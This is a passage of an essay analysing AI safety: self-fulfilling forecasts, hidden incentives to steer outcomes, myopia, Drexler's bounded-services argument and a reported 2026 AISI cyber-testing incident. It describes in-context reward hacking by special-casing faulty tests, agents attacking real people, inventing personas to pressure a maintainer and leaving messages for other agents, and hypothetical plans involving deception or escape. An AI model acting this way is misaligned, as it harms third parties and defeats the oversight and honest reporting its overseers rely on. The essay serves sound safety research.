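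Language models can also learn this way. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) describes LaMer, a training method that counts rewards across a series of attempts at the same task, as RL² does. The model reflects on its earlier attempts before trying again. The training encourages it to explore in the first attempts and then use what it has learned.

### What separates these networks from a regression fitter

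A regression fitter could produce the estimates of 2/3 and 0 in the bandit example. To turn it into an in-context reinforcement learner, we have to let it output an action, train it to choose actions that lead to more reward, and put the results of those actions into its context. Wang and colleagues' network has rewards in its context but no actions, so it only fits data. Vintix II with a fixed demonstration has both, but its actions don't change the data it learns from. With feedback from the environment, a choice affects both the next reward and the next set of examples, which makes it useful to try arm B.

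Unlike the regression layer, such a network is also partly retargetable. The same weights can lead the agent to any of the 81 squares in Dark Room, depending on where it has found a reward.

The network still lacks several things that a lasting goal about the wider world would require. In RL², the objective covers one trial, and the memory is erased when the trial ends. The network may give up reward now to get more later in the trial, but training doesn't reward it for preparing for the next one. The bandits and grids contain only arms or squares, so nothing in them would lead the network to represent the computer that calculates its rewards or the people who could change them. High scores also don't show that the network compares actions by their predicted results, since it may have learned rules that link certain records to certain actions.

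The method doesn't impose the first two limits. Developers could lengthen the trial or keep the memory between tasks, and a language model trained with a method like LaMer already has information about computers and people. How far ahead such an agent plans would then depend much more on how much time its training rewards cover.

### The forecast about Decision Transformers

In 2022, davidad predicted that someone would find consequentialist optimizers in Decision Transformers, which learn from recorded play and take a requested reward as part of their input. These networks can respond to the request without planning, though it makes them sound like planners. If someone requests a score of 10, the network can output what players who scored 10 did in similar positions, without working out where those actions lead. According to Laskin and colleagues, these networks also don't improve through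 trial and error, probably because their contexts are shorter than an episode.

The forecast doesn't appear to have come true so far. The Sokoban network is recurrent and learned from rewards instead of recorded games, so it doesn't fulfill the forecast. The chess network Leela is closer to a Decision Transformer because it is a transformer that learned by imitation, but nobody gives it a target score.

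## A forecasting system whose forecasts change the outcome

Networks that learn from rewards take actions that affect their own later data. A forecasting model only outputs a number, but people may act on that number and so change the predicted outcome. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such forecasts performative. For example, traffic forecasts change traffic, and stock price forecasts change trading and therefore prices. A model that only fits data can have large effects on the world in this way. It may also steer the world by favoring forecasts with convenient effects, depending on how people train and select it.

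### Refitting to data that the forecast has changed

Suppose a bank forecasts that *p* percent of a group of borrowers will default. The higher the forecast, the more interest it charges them, and higher interest makes more of them default. The actual percentage is

outcome = 10 + 0.5*p*

If the bank first forecasts that no borrowers will default, 10% do. It refits the model to the new data and forecasts 10%, so it raises interest rates and 15% default. The next forecasts are 15%, 17.5% and 18.75%, each halving the remaining distance to 20%. At 20% the forecast is correct, since 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20, and refitting no longer changes it.

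The default rate has risen from 10% to 20% because of how the bank sets interest rates. The model scored candidate numbers by how well they fitted the latest records, and it never compared one default rate with another.

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if refitting it to the outcomes it causes leaves it unchanged. They proved that repeated refitting converges to a single stable model if the loss is well behaved and outcomes respond weakly enough to the forecast. When the forecast is a single number and the loss is squared error, the second condition requires that a one-point change in the forecast move the outcome by less than one point. In the bank's case, the outcome moves by half a point.

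Otherwise refitting may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below 1/2 and 0 if not, so the forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Epidemic forecasts could behave like this if people stayed home whenever the forecast was bad and went out whenever it was good.

A stable model may also be a poor one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases in which refitting converges to the model with the highest error, when each model's error is measured on the outcomes it causes.

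### Causing a bank run to be right about it

Suppose a newspaper publishes a system's forecasts about a bank. If the forecast is for a run, frightened customers withdraw their money, and a run follows 99% of the time. If the forecast is for calm, a run follows 20% of the time. The system can therefore forecast either a 99% or a 20% chance of a run, and either forecast will be correct once people have read it.

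They are not equally good for the system's record. Let *p* be the published probability of a run and *f*(*p*) the actual probability after publication. The expected squared error is

(*p* − *f*(*p*))² + *f*(*p*)(1 − *f*(*p*))

The left part measures how wrong the forecast is, and the right part measures how unpredictable the outcome is. The left part is zero for both honest forecasts. The right part is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 after announcing a run and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 after announcing calm. A system that chose forecasts only for their accuracy after publication would therefore announce the run.

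A regression over past data doesn't make this comparison. If its data cover 100 weeks in which the newspaper announced calm and 20 runs followed, the unpredictability is 0.16 whatever the model outputs, because those runs have already happened. The model can only reduce the left part of the error, by forecasting 20%. With data from weeks with each announcement, it could estimate both rates, but something else would still have to compare the two announcements and pick the one with the lower error.

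Choosing for accuracy can also favor false forecasts. In a version of another example from Perdomo and colleagues, a coin lands heads with a probability of 52 + 0.2*p* percent when the published forecast is *p* percent. Only a forecast of 65% matches the probability it produces, and its expected squared error is 0.2275. A forecast of 70% raises the actual probability only to 66%, but the error falls to 0.2260 because the coin has become more predictable.

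In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never exactly honest unless it assigns some outcome a probability of zero. With two possible outcomes, a suitable scoring rule can make the dishonesty as small as desired, provided that the forecast's influence has a known limit, but no rule can do this with three or more outcomes.

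They also studied refitting, which treats the outcomes as fixed while it adjusts the forecast. Under suitable conditions it leads to an honest forecast, but the starting point determines which one. In their bank example, the honest forecasts of a run are 10%, 60% and 90%. Refitting drifts down to 10% if it starts slightly below 60%, and up to 90% if it starts slightly above. A system that only fits data can therefore help cause a run because of where it started, not because runs are easy to predict.

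*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives two reasons to doubt that people would ignore a forecast of something terrible. If people act only on forecasts that look good, a system that selects forecasts for accuracy has an incentive to find predictable futures that look good to readers. People may also bring about a bad outcome because acting on the forecast is rational for each of them. For example, a customer who expects a bank run should withdraw her money, even if everyone would be better off if no one did.

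### Training that would reward steering

Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a forecasting system whose makers disagree over whether it will manipulate the world. An intern points out that several forecasts may be self-fulfilling, so the system must somehow choose between them. A mathematician answers that training only moves the system's outputs toward what they should have been, which might never lead to a self-fulfilling forecast. An economist compares the system to a prediction market, where traders can profit by causing surprises that only they foresaw. Demski didn't intend any of the characters to be completely right, because the answer depends on the details of the training.

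The most direct way to reward steering is to score forecasts after publication and credit them for their effects on the outcome. Some researchers recommend this for practical reasons. *Outside the Echo Chamber* looks for models with the lowest error on the outcomes they cause, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the whole field as a search for models that do well on the data they induce. This is a natural goal for a lender who wants accurate forecasts, but it also rewards announcing the bank run.

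*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways steering could arise without anyone training for it directly. A network might contain a search, learned or built in, that compares forecasts by their expected score. A network trained only on historical data might start to steer when it is used with information that its forecasts affect the outcome. Developers might also replace gradient descent with another training method. A selection process outside gradient descent, such as market competition, might also favor steering. If every town had its own forecasting firm and customers kept the firms with the best records, firms that happened to announce runs would survive more often.

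### Hidden incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested the effect of such outside selection. They call an incentive present if some behavior would improve a learner's performance, and hidden if the learner behaves as though it weren't there.

In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so the best guess for each would be 0 if guesses had no effect on the numbers. But a guess above 0.5 for the second number makes the first number exactly 0 at the next step. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Guessing 0 for both then gives an average total squared error of 2 per step. Always guessing 0 for the first number and just over 0.5 for the second lowers the total to about 1.25, because it removes the first number's error of 1 and adds about 0.25 to the second's.

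Ordinary gradient descent passed the test because it didn't learn to make this sacrifice. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner had its own copy of the environment, so a learner that guessed high got the easier numbers itself afterwards. Large populations often learned to guess high.

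In the other test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now but raises it by a full point in the next round. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per round, and one that always defects gets −1/2. The researchers trained the agents only on the current round's reward, so they should have learned to defect. Agents with ordinary training did, but agents with population-based training often cooperated, especially when the population was large and selection was frequent.

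Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, failed even without outside selection. In three of five runs, it produced agents that cooperated 80–90% of the time, although it too counted only the current reward. The agents usually repeated their last move, so cooperation mostly followed cooperation and earned 0, while defection mostly followed defection and earned −1/2. The value estimates for the current move therefore included the effect of the previous one.

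Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. The recommender was scored on how accurately it predicted clicks. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, but users' interests also changed faster and further. When recommenders were compared at the same accuracy, those from population-based training had changed their audience more, but only at accuracies above 60%. The simulation has these effects built in, so any recommender causes some change, and the experiment shows only that selection can increase it.

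The learners in the first two tests were tiny. In the prisoner's dilemma, a single number determined how often the agent defected, so it couldn't have contained a search or a model of the future. The outer training loop compared the learners and kept those that had done well in the environments they had changed. Steering therefore doesn't require a learned optimizer, and examining the network for one wouldn't reveal this kind of problem.

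### Feedback loops in a language model's context

A similar loop can form without any change to the weights. Suppose a language model writes posts for a company, and its context includes each post and the number of replies it received. If angry posts get more replies, the model can learn this pattern from the context and write angrier ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes agents that process their own earlier outputs and become more toxic as they increase engagement on social media. The model gets no feedback that would correct this, because the context includes engagement but not harm.

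*COBALT* (2026) calls this in-context reward hacking, a term it credits to several papers from 2024, including work by Pan and colleagues. In its programming experiments, models received feedback from faulty test cases, which they could not edit, and then revised their code. If a faulty test requires a function to return 5 for 2 + 2, a model can pass by adding a special case that makes the program worse. Even the latest models made changes like this a considerable number of times.

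*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) links such behavior to in-context reinforcement learning. The comparison fits because the posting model learns from replies much as a bandit player learns from rewards. This case is closer to the bank run than to the default forecasts, since the model now selects outputs for their effects. A safeguard that applies only during training may not prevent this, because the feedback loop forms when people use the model.

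### Myopia and its strongest defense

The main proposed safeguard is myopia, which means scoring each output only on its immediate result, so that the learner gets no credit for making later questions easier. *MONA* (2025) defines a myopic reinforcement learner as one that chooses the action with the highest reward at the current step and ignores all later rewards. To keep such agents useful, the method makes the immediate reward reflect the approval of an overseer who considers the long term. The foresight then comes from the overseer rather than from feedback about what worked.

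Demski's *Partial Agency* gives the strongest argument that ordinary predictors are myopic. Suppose a network could make a later question much easier by giving a slightly worse answer to an earlier one. Gradient descent weakens whatever produced the worse answer and strengthens whatever gets the later question right, which may have had nothing to do with making that question easier. The part that manipulates tends to lose out because other parts of the network can benefit from the manipulation without being weakened for it. Reinforcement learning is different because it is designed to credit actions for later rewards.

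This explains why ordinary gradient descent passed Krueger and colleagues' number test. Each high guess increased the current error, and the gradient did not include the benefit at the next step. No one has to penalize manipulation or even anticipate it, a considerable advantage over listing forbidden behaviors.

### Where myopia fails

A myopic system can still choose between self-fulfilling forecasts. The bank run improves the score of the forecast that causes it, so a system that optimizes only for its immediate result can forecast the run. To prevent this, training has to ignore a forecast's effects on its own outcome as well as on later questions. Regression on past data meets this condition because the outcomes are already fixed.

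Population-based training got around myopia in a different way, by selecting non-myopically between myopic learners. Krueger and colleagues tried to fix this by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that when one learner made a sacrifice, a different one benefited. This reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly its normal level in both small tests, although agents in some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Moving the learners did not work well on the simulated news site. Developers who repeatedly keep whichever forecasting model did best in use could unintentionally create the same kind of selection.

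Demski's argument could also fail for a learned optimizer, as he acknowledges. The argument relies on different parts of a network competing for credit, but a single internal planner might produce both the sacrifice and the later success, and so receive credit for both. A network might also give myopic answers throughout training while having longer-term goals internally.

A commenter on *Partial Agency* raised the more extreme possibility that a learned optimizer might aim to lower the number in the computer's memory that records its loss. It would give good answers until it found an output that exploited a software flaw and let it overwrite that number. Another commenter said they would be very surprised by this, because training tends to produce objectives that are simple to state in terms of the input, and this one requires a detailed model of the computer. The first commenter replied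 that with enough training on diverse data, training might still favor the complicated objective because it gives better scores. The danger is remote for the networks that fit regressions because, like the Sokoban network, they have no model of the computer they run on.

### Removing the incentive or the choice

Some researchers ask for conditional forecasts, which state what would happen under each possible response. This removes the effect of the response on the forecast, but if someone uses the forecasts to choose the response, the predictor has a new incentive to misreport. Hudson repeats an example in which action A succeeds 50% of the time and action B 25% of the time. If the predictor reports these probabilities accurately, the user picks A, and the predictor's expected logarithmic score is −0.69. If it instead reports 20% for A, the user picks B, whose outcome is easier to predict,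 and the expected score rises to −0.56.

Hudson's remedy is to use two or more predictors and score each relative to the others. Making the world more predictable then gives no predictor an advantage, because it raises all their scores equally. In a small simulated environment, this training prevented steering and also removed steering that models had already learned. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) instead tries to remove the choice between self-fulfilling answers by having the system report a set of values. For the bank, an unbiased report would have to include both 20% and 99%. This is less useful than a single number, but it gives the system no opportunity to choose the forecast that causes the run.

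*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea behind myopia to the whole training process, which must depend only on a fixed data set and prior assumptions. The predictor's published outputs must not feed back into training, and developers must not select later predictors based on what happened after publication. This would rule out both population-based training on real-world results and the lender's repeated refitting, even though refitting involves no goal.

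The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. A predictor could cause serious harm only by consistently underestimating that harm across many questions, and training never rewards that pattern. The proof assumes that dangerous predictors are rare among those that training could produce, which the researchers argue for but have not tested on a working system. They also have not settled parts of the design, including how to turn raw text into the data the predictor needs.

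An honest forecast can still start a bank run, so the design includes a separate check that withholds an answer if publishing it is predicted to add too much harm. The proof covers only goals that arise within the predictor, not honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or what happens when someone makes the predictor part of an agent.

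## Whether bounded optimization makes an AI service safe

Bengio and colleagues try to make a predictor safe by controlling everything that influences its training. Drexler relies instead on the limits of the task. He argued in his 2019 report that a system optimized hard for one bounded job will have little capacity left for anything else. The optimizers found in trained networks support part of this argument, because several of them search well for an answer and do nothing beyond giving it. But they also show that limiting the task and the training score doesn't limit the objective a network acquires for its own search. This weakness matters little for a service that forecasts sales, but much more for an agent that writes software and has internet access.

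### Why stronger optimization could make a system safer

Drexler expects more optimization to narrow what an AI system can do when its task is bounded. An efficient translation system will never plan a path for a vehicle, just as a race car can't carry a busload of passengers. Path planning would use computation without improving any translation, so an optimization process that penalizes computation would remove it. Writers on AI risk often treat optimization power as a source of danger, since a system that is better at reaching a goal may also reach it in ways nobody wanted. Drexler replies that this worry concerns open-ended goals and weak limits on resources.

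For the argument to hold, the objective must be limited in space, time and scope, and the score must penalize resource use and unintended effects that matter to people. Drexler considers these natural conditions for a service. Developers can also set the cost of computation above its market price to shape the system. A system with little computation to spare can't work out an elaborate plan with surprising side effects, even one that nobody thought to forbid.

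Suppose developers score translation systems by their quality, minus a tenth of a point for each unit of computation. A system with a quality of 90 that uses 100 units scores 80. If adding a long-term planner uses 20 more units and improves no translations, the score falls to 78 and the developers remove the planner. But if the planner raised the quality to 95, the score would be 83 and they would keep it. Drexler writes that a component might do things its developers don't know about, but nothing "both costly and irrelevant to external objectives". Under this claim, a hidden capability can still survive if it uses little computation or is useful.

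Ordinary training applies this pressure only indirectly. A network of fixed size usually does the same amount of arithmetic whatever its weights are, so leaving part of the network idle saves no computation during training. The pressure comes from competition for limited capacity and from developers replacing large networks with smaller ones. Spare capacity can matter. In the regression experiments, larger networks kept memorizing for longer.

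Drexler's proposal allows a service to be complex inside. In an email that Shah published with his permission, Drexler wrote that flexible computation for bounded tasks "seems simply useful", however far ahead the system plans and however much it has to know. A learned optimizer inside a service is therefore a problem for his proposal only if the optimizer's objective extends beyond the task, or if an objective that stays within the task can still lead to serious harm.

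### Searches that stop at the answer

The regression layer is the clearest example supporting Drexler's view, because the score it optimizes depends only on its input. The faster methods in deeper networks make the predictions more accurate without changing the objective.

Games are a harder test because they require planning. The chess network Leela looks ahead, but it can only evaluate positions and suggest moves. A commenter on Shah's summary of the 2019 report used a similar example, AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. The commenter thought that with continued training, AlphaZero could become far better than any human at Go without deciding to break out into the physical world to get more computing power.

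In the same discussion, Shah explained why training might never produce such an escape. In Drexler's view, competence comes from experience, so a system would have to try breaking out several times before becoming good at it. The first attempts would fail and wouldn't help with the task, so training would discourage them. Another commenter objected that a system this easily discouraged wouldn't be very intelligent, since people can notice that a good plan probably exists, work it out and succeed the first time.

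These arguments apply to different systems. A network that has learned only Go would have to discover the outside world by accident, whereas a system with broad knowledge of computers and people could combine what it knows into a plan it has never practiced. Drexler's ideal translator is closer to the second kind because it has broad knowledge despite its bounded task. The evidence from regression and games therefore supports his claim best for services that know very little.

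Optimization can also influence whether a capability develops inside a system or stays in a separate tool. Drexler expects that a system trained with access to an efficient tool won't develop the same ability internally. The built-in least-squares layer, which did the work of several learned layers, is a small example. A separate tool is easier to supervise because developers can see when the system uses it.

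### Limits on the task and limits on the objective

Training on next-token prediction produced a regression method, and training to imitate a chess program produced look-ahead, though nobody asked for either optimizer. We therefore can't tell from a description of a service's task what kind of search the service contains. After his exchange with Drexler, Shah thought it reasonable to expect systems that specialize in bounded tasks and don't search broadly for long-term plans, but he "would still worry about inner optimizers" and didn't know what Drexler thought about that worry.

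Penalizing computation during training doesn't settle whether a service is safe. Suppose one translation system searches for the best translation of the current text, while another searches for whatever will keep its users satisfied over the next year. During training, good translations best serve both objectives, so both systems reach a quality of 90. If the longer-term objective takes an extra 0.1 units of computation to represent, the scores after subtracting the penalty are 80 and 79.99. The penalty barely favors the first system, because the second had no reason to do long computations for planning during training. It would do them only later, when an opportunity made a long plan worthwhile.

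This example shows that a far-reaching objective could survive the pressure Drexler describes, but not that training would produce one. Experiments with small networks give good reason to expect unintended objectives, but much less reason to expect far-reaching ones. In the game CoinRun, for example, the agent's unintended goal was to run to the right, which is simpler than finding a coin and no more ambitious.

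Drexler also separates learning from performance. Developers can train a system, stop the training and use the result as a stable product. Shah objected that this misses the main worry, which is systems that learn or plan during use, perhaps with the help of an external memory. Networks that learn from rewards in their context learn during use even though their weights are fixed. Freezing the weights fixes how such a network learns but not what it will have learned by the end of a task.

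### A bounded request for a cancer cure

Even an optimizer that does exactly what its developers intended can be dangerous if its job is to make plans. For example, a service might work for one hour and then output a 20-page plan. Its results, resources and time are all limited, so it fits Shah's definition of a service, and he confirmed that he meant the definition to include plan makers. If the service ranks plans by how few people will have cancer in 30 years, a plan that leaves nobody alive ranks above one that leaves five million people with cancer. Someone can carry out the plan for decades after the service stops.

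Wei Dai, who writes frequently on AI safety, raised this problem in the comments on Shah's summary. He asked why being bounded would, on its own, prevent a service from planning human extinction as a cure for cancer, or from planning to deceive the people who might stop it. A person could read the plan and reject it, but Dai imagined someone in a hurry who had removed the parts meant for human readers and sent the plans straight to machines.

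Drexler's 2019 report responds to a similar example from Nate Soares, in which a system asked to cure cancer steals resources and kidnaps test subjects. Drexler answers that "curing cancer" involves many tasks, including developing techniques, running experiments, allocating money, treating patients and regulating the whole process. He finds it hard to imagine developers training one generic system to do all of this. Law and institutional rules already require human oversight of much of the work. AI could strengthen that oversight by describing how a proposal would affect people and predicting which parts they would object to.

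Drexler treats strategic planning in much the same way. Missile defense and financial trading can require decisions faster than people can make them, so competition pushes people to hand those decisions to machines. Long-term strategy leaves more time, and a system that can make excellent decisions can instead suggest excellent options for a person to choose from. Even in an emergency, a leader could scan a short list and pick one. A strategy that people approved in advance can also include fast responses, as US nuclear strategy does. Drexler expects senior decision makers to keep their authority, because the risks of giving it up would grow and the benefits would shrink.

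The options also don't have to be optimized to win anyone's approval. A planner can estimate what would follow from each option without being rewarded for which one is chosen, unlike a forecaster that gains by changing what people do. Developers would have to preserve this difference, because if customers keep the planning services whose advice they accept most often, they select for persuasive services.

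Shah conceded that his first answer to Dai's question was wrong. He now answered that goals such as gathering resources would be "one level up", in the plan rather than in the service that wrote it. He felt that this made the problem easier to address but couldn't fully explain why. One reason he gave was that the danger arises only when someone asks for a plan that maximizes an outcome, so users could instead ask for a sensible interpretation of their request. Another was that a written plan is easier to inspect than the inside of a network.

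A service that lists deception as step 14 of a plan has not deceived anyone yet, and its user can refuse to take that step. But this protection depends on someone reading and understanding the plan, and in Dai's example no one reads it. A long technical plan could also contain a harmful step that looks harmless to everyone who checks it.

Peter McCluskey, another participant, first replied that Drexler would consider "cure cancer" too broad a goal to give to software, and would want people to divide it into narrower tasks. After rereading the report, McCluskey gave a somewhat more complicated account, in which senior decision makers would have services powerful enough to produce plans with dangerously broad goals, and would probably restrict access to those services. This works only if fairly responsible organizations develop such services well before anyone else has equally powerful AI.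 McCluskey found that plausible, but considered it one of the weakest parts of Drexler's analysis. On either reading, safety depends mostly on who may use the planner and what they ask it to do, and very little on the one-hour limit.

### Putting the services together

Dividing cancer research into bounded tasks creates the further task of deciding how the pieces fit together. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo argued that more powerful services are harder to make individually safe, while less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single agent.

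Some work is hard to divide among separate services. Ngo gave the example of writing his own post, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service could hold that impression while another wrote the post. People also use many of the same mental abilities for different jobs, so developers might find it efficient to combine services that need similar abilities. If the combined system could learn new tasks quickly, without retraining, it would resemble the general agent that CAIS was meant to replace. In-context learning makes this objection stronger than it was in 2019, because a single network with fixed weights can now handle many tasks that its developers never specified.

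If the services stay separate, something has to coordinate them. Ngo imagined an overseer service trained to combine others for arbitrary tasks. It would need broad knowledge of the world, and probably very long training episodes, so that it could carry out complex plans and check on their progress. An overseer with a goal of its own could use all the other services to pursue it. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too, in which case he and Drexler would disagree about whether such a design could compete.

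Ngo also doubted that people would stay in charge. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategy or on another AI's way of carrying it out, the company has little reason to keep the executive. The company might then give the whole system a goal such as maximizing shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and thought it more relevant than the other threats. The disagreement is partly about what companies and governments will choose, and experiments on networks can't resolve that part.

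### What language models changed

Drexler expected specialized systems to provide specialized services. When he reviewed his report in 2023, he acknowledged that one language model could instead translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. He still thought the idea of AI as a set of services fitted well, because developers adapt a general model to a particular job through further training and instructions. He was less comfortable with other parts of the report, because language models can imitate many kinds of people and so could readily act out the worst kinds of agent. General agents also seemed easier to build than he had thought, and he considered their development likely.

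The services picture has described the market well. Import AI (January 2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, credited Drexler with foreseeing that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of improving, interacting services, not as an independent agent.

The argument about race cars and buses has proved less accurate. An efficient translation system couldn't plan a route, but a language model sold as a translator can. Its developers have no reason to remove the ability, because other customers use the same model to plan routes. So an agent sold for a single job has usually been trained on many jobs, and it has abilities from all of them.

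Drexler's 2019 report gives a partial answer. It argues that people could apply skills from open-ended learning to bounded tasks, and that human-like skills don't imply human-like goals. If broad training did produce a dangerous agent, developers could use it to build compact systems that lack the dangerous knowledge and goals. Drexler also warned that flexible action in the human world brings special risks, citing the chatbot XiaoIce, whose training objectives included prolonging conversations as much as possible. But this answer concerns what developers could do with a broadly trained model, and doesn't show that a model they sell for one job has only that job as its goal.

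Drexler's more recent essays rely less on narrow training. In *The Resource Frame*, which he revised in January 2026, he contrasts training with evolution. Evolution selected whole organisms that survived, so self-preservation became the basis of their other traits. Training selects weights that perform well on tasks and doesn't score the system's survival. He argues that by default this produces systems that apply their intelligence when given a task or role. They may still pursue goals because of imitating human writing, reinforcement learning, or how people design and use them. Drexler calls such drives contingent and thinks developers can change them, unlike drives that come with intelligence itself.

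He thinks pessimists have to show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes a dangerous agent, while he only has to show that some designs stay under control. He explicitly doesn't claim that capable systems are automatically safe. This burden of proof is reasonable if the question is whether safe services are possible. But someone deciding whether to install a particular service needs to know whether that service is safe, which the existence of a safe design elsewhere doesn't show.

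*Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler's summary of this series of essays, repeats the argument about bounded tasks, but the main safeguard is now organizational. Several models propose competing plans, people choose among them, other systems carry out tasks with limited authority, and monitors report problems. This arrangement is meant to be safe even if some components are untrustworthy, so the claim that a learned optimizer would have no use for wider goals matters less than before. A footnote lists deceptive alignment among the remaining risks and calls them engineering and governance problems.

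### Three services with different limits

We can judge how much protection a bounded task gives with the same three questions we used to distinguish the regression layer from the maze planner. For example, a bakery chain might use one AI service to forecast demand, another to plan delivery routes and a third to maintain its software.

| | Demand forecaster | Route planner | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
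| What it searches | Models of past sales | Routes for the vans | Commands, code changes and written plans |
| What the score depends on | Fit to the sales records | Predicted deliveries and driving time | Unknown; training may have rewarded passing tests and pleasing users |
| What the choice changes | A number, and then the next order | A simulation, and later real traffic | Files, accounts and anything it can reach online |

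The forecaster's safety comes mostly from its boundary, since it only receives sales records and outputs the number of loaves to bake. If its internal objective is slightly wrong, the shop bakes too much or too little. The larger risk is in how the company uses the forecast. Suppose the service forecasts 80 loaves, the shop bakes 80, and 100 customers want one. The records show 80 loaves sold, so the forecast looks perfect and the next one may be just as low. The company should record when the shelves are empty and check whether it chooses between forecasters using results that their own forecasts influenced. Both are much higher priorities than looking for a hidden planner inside the network.

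The route planner compares actions by their results, but it can only choose roads, so it can't send messages or spend money. This limit doesn't guarantee good routes. For example, the company might test the planner in a simulator where every day starts with full tanks. Refueling on the way home takes ten minutes, so a planner scored on one day's driving time learns to skip it, and the real vans have no fuel the next morning. The short time horizon that gives the planner no reason to pursue long-term aims also gives it no reason to avoid long-term problems. Drexler's requirement that the score include unintended effects would solve this if someone thought of the fuel or an approval model flagged it.

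A wrong objective can also go unnoticed in a simulator. If the depot is always at the southern edge of the map, a planner that returns to the depot and a planner that drives south behave the same way. The company would have to test the planner in cities where the depot is elsewhere, much as researchers moved the coin in CoinRun. It should also check what the simulator leaves out, such as pedestrians or drivers' breaks. If the consequences were serious enough, it could examine the network's plans directly, as researchers did with Sokoban.

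The coding agent's task of making a program pass its tests also has a clear end point, but the task doesn't limit how the agent reaches it. The agent might correct the program, weaken the tests or ask a stranger online for help. Unlike the Sokoban network, it has information about computers, companies and the people who might interfere. Drexler's point about boundaries still applies, since the agent can't use a password it doesn't have. But with an internet connection, it can act in so many ways that it is hard to list everything it can affect.

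Before relying on such an agent, the company would have to check which accounts and systems it can reach and what it does when the task is impossible. It should also check whether the agent leaves behind anything that could influence later runs, and whether it acts differently in situations it classifies as tests. These checks can reveal dangerous behavior, but they don't identify the agent's internal objective. Researchers have matched the weights of a single regression layer to an algorithm, but nobody has done anything comparable for a whole coding agent.

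### A bounded task on the open internet

An incident in July 2026 showed that an agent can go far beyond the intended means while working on a task with a definite end. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring the cyber abilities of seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, each agent had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, in a simulated network. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

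In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions that targeted real people and organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

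The task was bounded in the ordinary sense, since finding the data would have completed it. AISI concluded that the agents were trying to solve the challenge and that the deception was a by-product. This is the exception Shah allowed for, an instrumental goal that helps with the task itself. A faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behavior. In some runs it led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but in others the agent had the instructions it needed and still went beyond the task. AISI had not specifically told the agents to avoid such methods.

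The runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents working on the challenge and explaining how to reuse accounts and other material it had created. Later agents found and used these. The limit on each run ended the agent's work, but the effects of that work persisted, and the internet served as the kind of external memory that Shah had worried about.

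None of this shows what Mythos 5 was optimizing internally. It may contain a search that ranks actions by whether they lead to the data, regardless of the harm they do, or it may have learned a habit of persistence from difficult training tasks, without any such search. AISI also couldn't be certain how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, tested this last possibility using simulated versions of the original evaluation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this conclusion. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Tests of models from other companies gave similar results. A simple misunderstanding is therefore a poor explanation.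 However, the study draws on the model's actions, answers and written reasoning, and a model may write a justification that played no part in choosing the action.

The conditions were unusual, and AISI can't yet estimate how likely such behavior is elsewhere. Still, the incident counts against relying on a bounded task to restrict an agent's methods. It fits better with Drexler's advice to control resources and information at a system's boundaries. AISI is introducing finer controls on internet access and monitors that can block actions during a test. AISI (2026) writes in a later post that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. These controls don't require knowing the model's objective, which is an advantage as long as nobody can determine it.

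### Prediction without goals

Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI, which they proposed in 2025, is an attempt to provide useful intelligence without an agent at all. One part of the system would produce theories that could explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would keep track of uncertainty. Suppose the question is whether a software change will expose customers' data. A theory with a probability of 75% puts the risk at 2%, and a theory with a probability of 25% puts it at 30%. The combined answer is

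0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 30% = 9%

A system that trusted only the more likely theory would answer 2% and miss most of the danger.

Drexler limits the task and lets a system plan as far ahead as the task requires. Scientist AI instead limits the system's purpose to explanation and prediction, so it doesn't aim to bring anything about. The system needs broad knowledge of the world to predict harm, so its safety has to come from training under conditions like those in the 2026 paper on disinterested predictors, not from limiting what it knows.

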